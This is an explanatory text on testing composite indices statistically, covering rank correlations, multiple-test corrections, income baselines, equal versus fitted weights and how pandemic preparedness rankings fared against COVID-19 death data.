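Having several outcomes and dates to choose from multiplies the number of tests a researcher can run. The Bonferroni correction is a simple safeguard that divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Suppose the researcher had tried three ways of counting deaths and four end dates, and reported only the combination in the table. The threshold would be 0.05 / 12, or about 0.4 per cent, so the rho of 0.83, which has a probability of about 1.5 per cent, would no longer pass. The correction is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as death counts from successive months do. It also works only if the researcher discloses how many tests were run.

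### Two indices published in 2026

Kancs (2026), in *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness*, ranks 28 European members of NATO by their capacity to turn economic resources into sustained military strength. The index gives equal weight to the wider economy, supply chain resilience, the defence industry, and logistics. Kancs uses Spearman's rho as the primary check of the index against outside measures because the study is mainly about the order of countries, and because several of those measures are ranks or are unlikely to have a straight-line relationship with the index. Kancs treats an absolute rho of 0.60 or more as strong evidence and one below 0.20 as weak or no evidence.

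The table gives some of Kancs's correlations, with intervals calculated by the approximation used above for the eight countries.

| Part of the index | Outside measure | Rho | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index | World Bank logistics index | 0.70 | 0.41 to 0.86 |
| Whole index | UN ranking of industrial competitiveness | −0.88 | −0.95 to −0.72 |
| Whole index | Global Innovation Index | 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.86 |
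| Logistics component | World Bank logistics index | 0.09 | −0.29 to 0.45 |
| Supply-chain component | Integration in the EU's goods market | −0.26 | −0.58 to 0.14 |

The correlation of −0.88 is in the expected direction, because rank 1 in the UN ranking is the best, but the correlation of −0.26 is in the direction opposite to the expected one. Kancs reports the second result as a failure to confirm the component and does not excuse it, though the trade measure is a poor match for strategic vulnerability. Supply-chain scores also range only from 0.718 to 0.829, so small errors could easily change the order of the countries.

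The two logistics rows show that the whole index agrees well with the World Bank's logistics measure, but the index's own logistics component hardly agrees with it. The agreement must therefore come mostly from the other components, perhaps because economically strong countries score well on almost everything. Kancs warns against treating the overall correlation as support for the logistics component, which also covers military matters, such as spare parts, that the World Bank does not measure.

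All of this evidence is concurrent, because the index is compared mostly with other indices and recent industrial data, and never with a later military outcome. Kancs says that the index is not a forecast of conflict and that no outside series directly measures the capacity in question. The strong correlations show that the index resembles other measures of industrial strength, but not whether high-ranked countries would replace lost equipment faster in a war.

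Mohan and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Developing a Subdistrict-Level Economic Progress Index Using Geospatial Data*, use satellite images, population maps and online street maps to score 357 subdistricts of the Indian state of Maharashtra. They averaged the scores for 35 districts and compared them with each district's gross domestic product (GDP) in four financial years, from 2021–22 to 2024–25. The measures gave quite different impressions:

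| Measure of agreement with district GDP | Range over the four years |
|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.88 |
| Pearson's r, with GDP on a logarithmic scale | 0.80 to 0.82 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.62 to 0.65 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.47 to 0.49 |

Mohan and Chattopadhyay attribute the gap to Mumbai, Pune and Thane, whose economies are far larger than those of the rural districts. The three cities strengthen r because they combine very high scores with very high GDP, whereas the extreme F in the eight-country example weakened it because F lay far from the line. In the abstract, they say that the index explains over 78 per cent of the variation in district GDP, which is the square of Pearson's r. The agreement looks more modest by Kendall's tau, which implies that the index puts roughly three out of four pairs of districts in the right order, compared with two out of four by guessing.

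Mohan and Chattopadhyay also pool the four years into 140 observations and get a rho of 0.655. But these are the same 35 districts counted four times, and lasting differences between places account for over 91 per cent of the variation in the subdistrict scores. Treating the observations as independent gives an approximate interval of 0.54 to 0.75. With 35 cases, the interval is 0.38 to 0.82, which is a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty.

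The paper handles multiple tests more carefully. It compares the index with five indicators from a household survey and applies the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold to 1 per cent. Every correlation is significant at that level except Pearson's r for improved sanitation, which is 0.37. Spearman's rho for the same indicator is 0.58 and is well within the threshold, so whether the index correlates significantly with sanitation depends on the choice of coefficient.

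Like the defence index, this one has not yet been tested against later outcomes. The GDP figures cover the same years as the scores. The paper describes one regression as a check of predictive validity, but that regression uses household wealth from a 2019–21 survey, while the scores in the paper's main cross-section are for 2024.

The GDP test also leaves out 2020–21, when the state's output fell by 7.6 per cent and the index rose by about 20 per cent. Mohan and Chattopadhyay argue that lockdowns distorted both the economy and its measurement that year, and that roads and schools do not disappear in a recession. The omission may matter little for ranking districts, since a statewide fall need not change their order. It matters more for Mohan and Chattopadhyay's proposal to use the index to estimate current economic performance before official figures appear, because the index rose in the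 one year when output fell sharply.

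## Whether an index adds anything to income, past outcomes and equal weights

An index can rank countries in nearly the right order and still add little to what national income already predicts. Rich countries tend to have more doctors, longer schooling and better laboratories, so an index made of such indicators usually rises with income. Many outcomes, such as survival, also improve with income. A back-test therefore needs a baseline, a simple predictor that the index should outperform. For countries, national income is the obvious choice. Last year's outcome is often a more accurate predictor than income. Comparing the index with an equally weighted average of its own components shows whether its choice of weights improves prediction.

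### What remains after income

Suppose the health agency extends its readiness index to most of the world, and an epidemic follows. A researcher measures the outcome so that higher is better, such as the share of people who survive. The outcome correlates at 0.60 with the index and at 0.65 with income, and the index and income correlate at 0.80 with each other.

The partial correlation estimates how closely the index and the outcome agree among countries with the same income. With x for the index, y for the outcome and z for income, the formula is

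r(x,y | z) = [r(x,y) − r(x,z) × r(y,z)] / √{[1 − r(x,z)²] × [1 − r(y,z)²]}

In the example, the partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.80 × 0.65) / √(0.36 × 0.5775) = 0.08 / 0.456 = 0.18. If the index held no information beyond income, its correlation with the outcome would be 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52. Only the excess of 0.08 over that figure is evidence that the index adds anything to income.

Explained variance leads to the same conclusion. Income alone explains 0.65² = 0.42 of the variation in the outcome. Income and the index together explain

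R² = [r(x,y)² + r(y,z)² − 2 × r(x,y) × r(y,z) × r(x,z)] / [1 − r(x,z)²] = 0.1585 / 0.36 = 0.44

The index therefore adds less than two percentage points to the variance that income explains. The index explains 36 per cent on its own, and adding income raises that by eight points. A researcher would need about 125 countries for a partial correlation of 0.18 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

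Even the remaining 0.18 may have nothing to do with readiness, because income per person is an imperfect measure of prosperity. Suppose general prosperity correlates at 0.93 with income, 0.86 with the index and 0.70 with the outcome, and nothing else links the three. Multiplying these figures in pairs gives 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60, the correlations in the example. An index that measured only prosperity would therefore still have a partial correlation of 0.18, because it would be a second measure of prosperity alongside income.

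### When income works through readiness

The agency could reply that money saves lives in an epidemic by paying for doctors and laboratories, so a researcher who controls for income also removes much of what the index measures. This is a fair objection to treating income as a rival cause. The index may also be more useful than income for deciding what to do, because a health minister can build laboratories more easily than double the national income.

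The researcher can test this reply, however. If income helped only through readiness, and the index measured readiness accurately, income would correlate with the outcome at 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. The index would keep a partial correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for income, and income would not improve the prediction once the index was known. In the example, income has the higher correlation with the outcome and keeps a partial correlation of 0.35 after adjusting for the index. Either income also helps in other ways, or the index measures readiness poorly.

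Adjusting for income makes a real effect harder to detect. The index shares 64 per cent of its variance with income, which leaves 36 per cent for the test. If errors unrelated to income make up 10 per cent of the original variance, they make up 28 per cent of the remainder. A low partial correlation is therefore weak evidence that readiness does not save lives, but much stronger evidence that the index adds little to a forecast based on national income, which anyone can look up. Rankings of pandemic preparedness have the same problem, because richer countries tend to score higher.

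### Last year's outcome as a baseline

Many outcomes change slowly. Suppose a business-climate index correlates at 0.70 with next year's foreign investment, while this year's investment correlates at 0.90 with next year's and at 0.75 with the index. The same formula then gives the index a partial correlation of only 0.09. Adding the index to a prediction based on this year's investment raises explained variance from 0.810 to 0.811.

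Past outcomes can be too strict a baseline. If good laws attracted investors ten years ago, this year's investment already includes their effect, so an index of those laws may add little to a forecast based on this year's investment, even though it measures a cause. A fairer test of such an index is whether it predicts changes in investment, especially over several years. A new disease has no earlier outcomes, so researchers have to compare the index with income and other baselines.

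### Redundancy in the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) was meant as an alternative to judging progress by income alone, but it follows income closely. *Ratings and rankings* reports that national income per person by itself accounts for about 84 per cent of the variance in the 2009 scores. This is partly because income carries a third of the index's weight. The index's four indicators (income, life expectancy, literacy and school enrolment) also correlate with one another at 0.70 to 0.81, so an HDI without income would still largely follow income.

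Economists call an index redundant if one of its components, or an older measure, already gives nearly the same ranking. McGillivray made this criticism of the HDI in 1991. The remaining 16 per cent of the variance could still be useful, for instance by identifying countries with high incomes and poor schooling. But a correlation between the index and its parts cannot show whether that remaining variance predicts anything.

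The same correlations also give the HDI an advantage, because the choice of weights hardly matters when the components rank countries similarly. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, call a comparison fully robust if no set of weights can reverse it. They prove that a comparison is fully robust exactly when the higher-ranked country does at least as well on every component.

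In the HDI for 2004, Australia led Sweden by 0.006 and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia was ahead of Sweden in health, education and income, so no weights could reverse the order. But Ireland was 0.037 behind Canada in health, and moving five percentage points of weight from each of the other two components to health was enough to put Canada ahead.

Foster and colleagues measure the robustness of such a lead as

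r* = lead at the original weights / (lead + largest deficit on any component)

For Ireland and Canada, r* = 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.037) = 0.14. Their order stays the same as long as the weights move no more than 14 per cent of the way from equal weights towards putting all the weight on one component.

They counted the fully robust pairs in three well-known indices. As a benchmark, the last column of the table adds the share of pairs in which k unrelated components would all favour the same country, which is (½)ᵏ⁻¹.

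| Index | Components | Countries | Fully robust pairs | Benchmark for unrelated components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2004 | 3 | 177 | 69.8% | 25% |
| Index of Economic Freedom, 2008 | 10 | 157 | 6.5% | 0.2% |
| Environmental Performance Index, 2008, as two broad components | 2 | 149 | 47.4% | 50% |
| The same index as six components | 6 | 149 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| The same index as ten components | 10 | 149 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

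The three environmental rows contain the same scores at different levels of detail. Robustness falls because the finer components disagree, not because there are more of them. Copying a component and splitting its weight between the copies would not change robustness. A later article, *Composite Indices* (2012), analyses the same three indices and examines what the link between robustness and correlation implies for redundancy.

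The two main components of the Environmental Performance Index, environmental health and ecosystem vitality, are almost unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of −0.05. They cannot both follow income closely, so the index is less likely than the HDI to be a substitute for income. But its ranking depends much more on the weights than the HDI's does. A back-test of this index or the Index of Economic Freedom therefore partly tests the publisher's choice of weights.

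### Ranges of rank

Full robustness is a strict standard, because a comparison must hold even when one component gets all the weight. If each component's weight must stay between 25 and 50 per cent, 91.8 per cent of the HDI comparisons hold, but only 21 of the 45 among the top ten countries do. The table shows some of these ten countries' ranks, recalculated from the component scores that Foster and colleagues report, with half the weight on one component and a quarter on each of the others. The ten countries are ranked only against one another.

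| Country | Equal weights | Half on health | Half on education | Half on income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Iceland | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ireland | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Japan | 7 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| United States | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

A publisher could print the range of ranks each country gets under different reasonable weights, such as "3 to 10" beside Japan's rank of 7. Readers would see that Norway's place near the top is secure and that the order of Japan and the United States depends mostly on the weights. The range itself depends on which weights count as reasonable. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, start from an agreed minimum and maximum weight for each component, which at least lets readers see this judgement.

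Ranges should also account for how the publisher combines the components. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues explain that in an arithmetic mean, a gain in one indicator offsets a loss in another at a constant rate. In a geometric mean, the weaker an indicator becomes, the more the others must rise to offset a further loss. A country that scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two indicators beats one that scores 0.55 on both by the arithmetic mean (0.60 to 0.55) but loses by the geometric mean (0.52 to 0.55). Countries with such uneven scores should have the widest ranges.

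### Stated weights and actual influence

*Ratings and rankings* measures a component's importance by the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if the component were the same everywhere. When the component and the index have a linear relationship, this share is their squared correlation. Readers usually judge importance by the component's weight instead.

In its introductory example, a dean rates lecturers on publications, teaching and administration. The three scores have the same spread and count equally towards the total. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and neither is related to publications, the squared correlation with the total is 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the other two. By that measure, publications have about a third of the influence of teaching, despite the equal weights.

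Published indices have the same problem. In the 2009 HDI, weights ranged from 11 per cent for school enrolment to 33 per cent for income, but all four indicators had roughly equal influence. In the Sustainable Society Index, two components each carried two-sevenths of the weight, but one accounted for about two-thirds of the variance and the other for roughly a tenth, because some components were negatively correlated. The researchers also looked for weights that would give each component its stated importance. For four of the five indices they tried, including the 2009 HDI, they could do this only by making some weights negative.

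If an index predicts an outcome, its most heavily weighted component is not necessarily the reason. Income may largely determine a ranking even when the index gives it a small weight.

Weights also set a rate of exchange between components. According to *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a critique from New York University's Development Research Institute, the HDI introduced that year implicitly valued an extra year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe and $8,800 in Qatar. The new index multiplied its components, and Zimbabwe's income score was so close to zero that a tiny rise in income raised the total as much as an extra year of life did. Yet in *Ratings and rankings* this version of the HDI has the best match between stated weights and influence, so an index that looks statistically balanced can still imply exchange rates that few people would defend.

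### Equal weights against fitted weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presents evidence that equal weights often predict outcomes in new cases as well as, or better than, weights fitted to past data. The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes for three of the paper's data sets.

| Outcome | Cases and predictors | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
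|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 predictors | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students | 90 students, 10 predictors | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by teachers | 111 students, 3 predictors | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Fitted weights always do best on the cases used to fit them. On new cases, they did worse than equal weights in both groups of students and better only among the patients, where the researchers had 78 cases per predictor. This agrees with a rule of thumb that Dawes gives, that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor to beat equal ones. The grades data had nine cases per predictor, and the teachers' ratings had about 18 because the researchers fitted the weights on only half the students.

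Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explains why equal weights lose so little accuracy. For a standardised predictor uncorrelated with the others, using a weight a instead of the best weight β lowers the share of variance explained by only (β − a)². If the best weight is 0.9, a weight of 0.8 lowers it by one percentage point. Fitted weights partly reflect noise and a few extreme cases in the original sample, and neither is likely to recur in the same form. Equal weights avoid both problems because they are not estimated from the sample.

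The result holds only under certain conditions:

- The builder must know the direction in which each predictor works, and drop predictors with little or no relation to the outcome.
- The predictors must have the same spread. Min-max normalisation does not ensure this.
- The predictors should not be negatively correlated. Dawes notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated. If X and Y correlate at 0.74, the average among the HDI's indicators in 2009, the figure rises to 0.97. At −0.62, the lowest correlation between components of the Sustainable Society Index, it falls to 0.36, so the weights matter a great deal.

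Wainer's proof also assumes that the best weights all lie between 0.25 and 0.75, or in another range of the same width. If the predictors are unrelated to each other, four weights of 0.5 would explain all the variation in the outcome. The theorem therefore applies most directly to a few strong predictors, and less clearly to an index with dozens of weak ones.

Country indices are especially prone to overfitting because the number of countries is fixed. By Dawes's rule, 190 countries are enough to estimate weights for roughly 10 to 12 indicators. The 2008 Index of African Governance had 57 indicators for 48 countries. Estimating a weight for each indicator would require at least 855 countries under the same rule, and with only 48 an ordinary regression has no unique solution.

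Researchers still disagree about when regression weights predict better than simpler ones. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, ran large comparisons on real and synthetic data. They concluded that social scientists should almost always weight predictors equally or by each one's correlation with the outcome. Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, found that ordinary regression weights predict better in more realistic simulations. An index builder can test this for a particular outcome by fixing the simple and regression weights in advance and comparing how well each set predicts later events.

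A single predictor sometimes beats a weighted combination of several. Dawes describes a study in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly. Fitted models classified about 78 per cent correctly, and the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 per cent correctly. A simple model has also forecast better than indices of state fragility.

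## Pandemic preparedness rankings and the first tests against COVID-19 deaths

COVID-19 allowed researchers to test an index under unusually good conditions. Three organisations ranked 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics in October 2019, about two months before China reported the first cases, so the scores could not contain any information about the pandemic. Nearly every country soon faced the same virus. In the first tests, countries with higher scores reported more deaths per head.

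### What the rankings measure

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index is a joint project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, collected the data. In *Global Health Security Index*, Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues (2019) describe a framework of 140 questions sorted into 34 indicators and six categories. They developed it with 21 experts from 13 countries.

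| Category | Examples of what it covers | United States: score and rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Safety and security of dangerous pathogens | 83.1 (1st) |
| Detection and reporting | Real-time laboratory data, trained field epidemiologists | 98.2 (1st) |
| Rapid response | Yearly tests of emergency operations centres | 79.7 (2nd) |
| Health system | Doctors and nurses per head, plans to hand out medicines in an emergency | 73.8 (1st) |
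| Compliance with international norms | Published outside assessments, reports under the Biological Weapons Convention | 85.3 (1st) |
| Risk environment | Government effectiveness, public confidence in government | 78.2 (19th) |

Analysts used only information that governments or international bodies had made public, so an unpublished emergency plan earned no points. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, followed by the United Kingdom with 77.9 and the Netherlands with 75.6. Equatorial Guinea came last. In late February 2020, President Trump cited the first place as evidence that the United States was ready for COVID-19, according to Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman (2021), in *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*

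Cameron and colleagues concluded that no country was fully prepared. The average score was 40.2, or 51.9 among high-income countries. They wanted to expose gaps and attract money and political attention to them, and they did not forecast deaths in each country. That forecast came from the researchers who tested the index. Some commentators hold that such a tool can be useful without predicting deaths.

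The World Health Organization (WHO) has its own measures of preparedness. Under the binding International Health Regulations, each government assesses its own capacities every year. Governments can also volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation (JEE), in which a team of outside experts reviews the country's self-assessment, then spends a week there making its own assessment. By July 2020, 110 countries had completed one. The ReadyScore averages a country's JEE results across 19 technical areas on a scale from 0 to 100. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) points out that the JEE is meant to help a country track its own progress, not to compare countries.

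The Epidemic Preparedness Index, also from 2019, ranks 188 countries. It puts more emphasis on general conditions, and its five parts cover public health, infrastructure, institutions, economic resources and communication with the public.

*Global mapping of epidemic risk assessment toolkits* lists correlations between these measures:

| Measure | Who makes the assessment | Correlation with the JEE |
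|---|---|---|
| Epidemic Preparedness Index | Outside researchers, from international statistics | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| GHS Index | Outside researchers, from public documents | 0.82 |
| WHO annual self-assessment | The government itself | 0.57 |

The measures that involve outsiders agree well with one another, and less well with governments' opinions of themselves. This agreement is only concurrent evidence.

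### A check against older diseases

*Validation analysis of Global Health Security Index (GHSI) scores 2019* (Boyd, Wilson and Nelson, 2020) compared the GHS Index with deaths from diseases that were already common. The main outcome was the share of each country's 2017 deaths caused by communicable diseases, a category that also included malnutrition and the deaths of mothers and newborns. Across 195 countries the rank correlation was −0.56, so countries with higher scores tended to have a smaller share of deaths from these causes. The correlation with deaths per head from five infectious diseases, including HIV and tuberculosis, was weaker, at −0.43. JEE ReadyScores correlated more strongly with both outcomes, at −0.78 and −0.73, but were available for only 93 countries.

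These results were encouraging, but they are weak evidence of predictive validity because the deaths came two years before the scores. They may also partly reflect prosperity. Risk environment was the category that correlated most strongly with communicable deaths (−0.71), and it has a rank correlation of 0.91 with national income per person. Rapid response, which is closer to what a government does in an epidemic, correlated less strongly (−0.37). When Boyd and colleagues adjusted for income and population, the share of communicable deaths still fell by 4.8 per cent for every ten-point increase in the index, so income per person did not account for the whole link.

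They also found some evidence of construct validity. Countries that had more than one case of SARS, a related coronavirus, in 2003 scored 13.8 points higher in 2019 than other countries with similar incomes. The gap was widest in detection and reporting, at 26 points. A measure of readiness should show this pattern if governments learn from epidemics.

### The first half of 2020

Haider and colleagues expected better-prepared countries to find their first COVID-19 case sooner. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had found a first case, each linked to travel from China. The GHS Index correlated at −0.32 with the number of days to detection, a negative relationship as expected. But the risk of importing the virus, estimated from air travel, correlated at −0.61, and the index explained very little of the remaining variation. Countries with many passengers from China probably found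 cases early because the virus arrived early.

The second outcome was deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Death rates tended to be higher in countries that scored as better prepared, with correlations of 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE. Both correlations are weak, and neither index significantly predicted death rates once Haider and colleagues accounted for age and other national characteristics. Each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher.

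Age is a confounder because rich countries tend to have both older populations and higher preparedness scores. Suppose the score correlates at 0.55 with the share of older people, and that share correlates at 0.60 with deaths. The score would then correlate with deaths at 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 even if preparedness had no effect on them.

Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, limited their test to 36 OECD members, most of them rich. They ranked these countries on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests up to 15 May 2020 and averaged the four ranks. This average had a rank correlation of −0.41 with the GHS ranking (p = 0.013), so countries that ranked higher for preparedness tended to perform worse. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the index, performed best of the 36. The Netherlands (third in the world on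 the index), the United Kingdom (second) and Sweden (seventh) took the last three places.

Their outcome is itself a poor composite index. The recovery rate was 124 per cent in New Zealand and below 0.5 per cent in the United Kingdom, Spain, Norway and the Netherlands, which must reflect how these countries kept records. But these flaws do not explain the result. The rank correlation is −0.40, almost the same as with the composite outcome, if we use only the ranks for deaths per million that Abbey and colleagues report.

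Kaiser and colleagues compared the GHS ranking with a ranking by deaths per million for 178 countries on 16 June 2020. Only 20 countries had a death rank within 20 places of their GHS rank. Two unrelated rankings would agree this closely for about 39 countries, so the index did worse than chance by this measure. The comparison did not adjust for age or the quality of death records, and many countries with low scores and few recorded deaths had young populations.

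### Explanations for the failure

Countries with higher GHS scores still tended to have higher death rates in the autumn of 2020. In *Explaining covid-19 performance*, an analysis in the medical journal *BMJ*, Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.35 between GHS scores and death rates up to 19 October. They noted that the Epidemic Preparedness Index had also put the United States and the United Kingdom in its highest categories. They thought the GHS Index was right that the world as a whole was unprepared, but that it misidentified which countries were unprepared.

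They proposed ten reasons, several of which concern things the index left out, such as geography, political leadership, sick pay and the strength of community organisations. Australia and New Zealand could close their borders more easily than countries with busy land crossings. Vietnam, which ranked 50th, had a public health system that stressed community responsibility, and recorded few deaths. Another reason is that countries don't always use the capacities they have. The United States scored well for training epidemiologists, but political interference kept its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from applying their knowledge.

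These explanations are plausible for the countries named, but Baum and colleagues chose them after seeing the results and did not test them across all countries. Unused capacity also cannot easily explain why high-scoring countries did worse than others, unless another factor raised their death rates or death counts.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) dealt with several such factors in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet*. They studied 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, using modelled estimates of infections and deaths corrected for under-reporting. They separated the infection rate, which depends on stopping the virus from spreading, from the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die.

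The analysis had three main steps:

1. They estimated what each country's infection rate would have been with average seasonal risk, altitude, income, population density and probable earlier exposure to similar viruses. They adjusted the fatality ratio for age, income, body weight, smoking and other health risks.
2. They compared the adjusted figures with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time. The Bonferroni correction lowered the significance threshold to about 0.0018.
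3. They checked whether the measures that mattered were also related to vaccination and to how much people reduced their movements.

Neither the GHS Index nor the JEE was associated with the adjusted infection rates or fatality ratios, and neither were their components. Age alone explained about 47 per cent of the variation in fatality ratios before adjustment, so differences in raw death rates partly reflect how old each population is.

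Trust was more closely associated with infections than preparedness rankings were. Countries where more people said that most others can be trusted had fewer infections, as did countries with more trust in government and those with less corruption. Trust in other people accounted for 16.5 per cent of the variation in infections, and trust in government for 7.4 per cent. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that, if these links are causal, raising trust in other people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented 40 per cent of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13 per cent.

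The condition "if causal" matters because low trust in other people goes closely with inequality and corruption, and the researchers tested each measure separately, so they could not isolate the effect of trust. Their outcome figures also come partly from a model's predictions, especially where records were poor. The GHS Index includes public confidence in government, but only as one item among many, so a useful indicator may have had little influence on the total.

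Tabarrok and Omberg reached a similar conclusion about preparedness and a different one about trust. Tabarrok summarises their paper in Marginal Revolution's *Is it Possible to Prepare for a Pandemic?* They used the GHS Index and its parts, controlled for demographic differences and looked at excess deaths as well as reported ones. Almost no form of preparedness reduced deaths or shortened the pandemic. General state capacity was one of the few things that seemed to help. They also concluded that lack of trust did not explain the United States' poor performance.

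Tabarrok suggests that one country's preparation may also benefit other countries. If its investment in vaccine research saves lives everywhere, death rates fall in prepared and unprepared countries alike. A correlation between countries' scores and their deaths would not show that benefit, however large.

### Preparedness rankings of American states

Comparing states within one country removes some differences in national policy and record-keeping. The CDC began developing the National Health Security Preparedness Index in 2012. Recent editions use 129 measures to score each state's readiness for emergencies that threaten health.

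Keim and Lovallo (2021), in *Validity of the National Health Security Preparedness Index as a Predictor*, compared the 2019 index scores of the 50 states and Puerto Rico with their excess deaths from March to August 2020. They found no significant relationship for the whole index (p = 0.16 with a low estimate of excess deaths and 0.08 with a high one) or for any of its six parts. They cautioned that this did not rule out a relationship.

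*State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) re-examined the question with more complete data and divided 2020 into three periods. It covered the 50 states and the District of Columbia and added a second index, from the non-profit Trust for America's Health. The table shows how many more or fewer deaths per 100,000 people were associated with one extra point on each index. Asterisks mark p-values below 0.05. The last column adds up the results for the three periods, which is valid because each regression uses the same states and scores.

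| Index and outcome | March to May | June to September | October to December | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National index, excess deaths | +21.1 | −18.5* | −16.8 | −14.2 |
| National index, reported deaths | +21.7* | −6.1 | −9.6 | +5.9 |
| Trust for America's Health, excess deaths | +9.9 | −4.3 | −3.8 | +1.8 |
| Trust for America's Health, reported deaths | +10.7* | +1.6 | −0.9 | +11.4 |

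In spring, better-prepared states had more deaths by every measure. Boyce attributes this to the virus striking the Northeast and Midwest early, when doctors knew little about it. Many states there had above-average preparedness scores. From June onwards, most of the associations between preparedness and deaths reversed. Keim and Lovallo may have found so little association because their six months combined spring with part of the summer.

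The direction of the association also depended on how deaths were measured. Over the whole period, a higher score on the national index was associated with fewer excess deaths but more reported deaths. Neither total is reliable enough to settle whether preparedness helped. Of the 12 separate results, three have p-values below 0.05, and none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

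### The balance of findings

*The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of the GHS Index published between 2020 and 2024. Many of the studies tested more than one outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Expected direction | No significant association | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases and testing | 13 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
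| Speed of transmission | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Deaths among confirmed cases | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Deaths in the population | 12 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Recovery and vaccination | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The row for deaths in the population adds up to 13 because one study appears twice, once for finding more deaths in high-scoring countries early in the pandemic and once for finding fewer after 2021. Altogether, 11 of the 40 findings support the index, 17 show no association and 12 link higher scores to worse outcomes.

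This count overstates the evidence because the studies used the same scores, overlapping sets of countries and a single pandemic. Some outcomes are also ambiguous. Prasiska and colleagues treat fewer confirmed cases as a success, but a country that is good at detecting cases will confirm more of them. They conclude that the index does not fully capture a country's ability to respond but is still useful for finding gaps.

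### Reported deaths and early cut-offs

Most early international tests used the COVID-19 deaths that governments reported. If two countries each lose 1,000 people per million to the disease, but one records 90 per cent of these deaths and the other 20 per cent, their official rates are 900 and 200 per million. This error is especially harmful in tests of the GHS Index, because one of its six categories rewards detection and reporting, so a country with a higher score is likely to record more of its deaths. A 2019 paper on the Epidemic Preparedness Index had already noted that countries with weak surveillance can appear to have better outcomes. It instead tested the index against the speed of outbreak reports and vaccination in the 2009 influenza pandemic.

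The early tests also stopped between May and October 2020, before vaccines were available and while the virus had hit some regions much harder than others. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between GHS scores and COVID-19 death rates in major European Union countries and the United Kingdom changed as the pandemic went on. It was 0.52 early in the pandemic, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, in the expected direction. The scores stayed the same throughout, so whether the index appeared to predict deaths depended on the date of the test.

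Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, list the same two weaknesses and a third, the failure to adjust for age. When they re-tested the index with corrected death counts, the results supported it outside island nations. But these weaknesses cannot explain every negative result. Bollyky and colleagues corrected for under-reporting, adjusted for age and followed countries until September 2021, and still found no benefit from a higher preparedness score.

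## How corrected death counts changed the verdict on preparedness rankings

An error in measuring the outcome can reverse the result of a back-test even if every index score is right. Suppose a well-prepared country, Norvia, reports 150 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, and a poorly prepared one, Sundra, reports 20. If Norvia records 95 per cent of its COVID-19 deaths and Sundra only 10 per cent, their true rates are about 158 (150 / 0.95) and 200 (20 / 0.10). Norvia therefore had the lower death rate, as the ranking predicted, although the reported figures suggested the opposite.

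If gaps in death records were unrelated to preparedness, they would usually weaken the correlation between scores and deaths without reversing it. A reversal is likely when higher-scoring countries record a larger share of their deaths, which tends to happen when a preparedness ranking rewards detection.

The invented figures are close to real ones. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared official counts for 2020 and 2021 with modelled totals. High-income countries had reported about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. Direct checks are rarer, but one study in Zambia that tested the dead for the virus found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count.

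### Adjusting for missing deaths and for age

Excess mortality does not depend on the diagnosis of each death, so it includes people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. It can also be negative, for example if lockdowns prevent more deaths than the virus causes.

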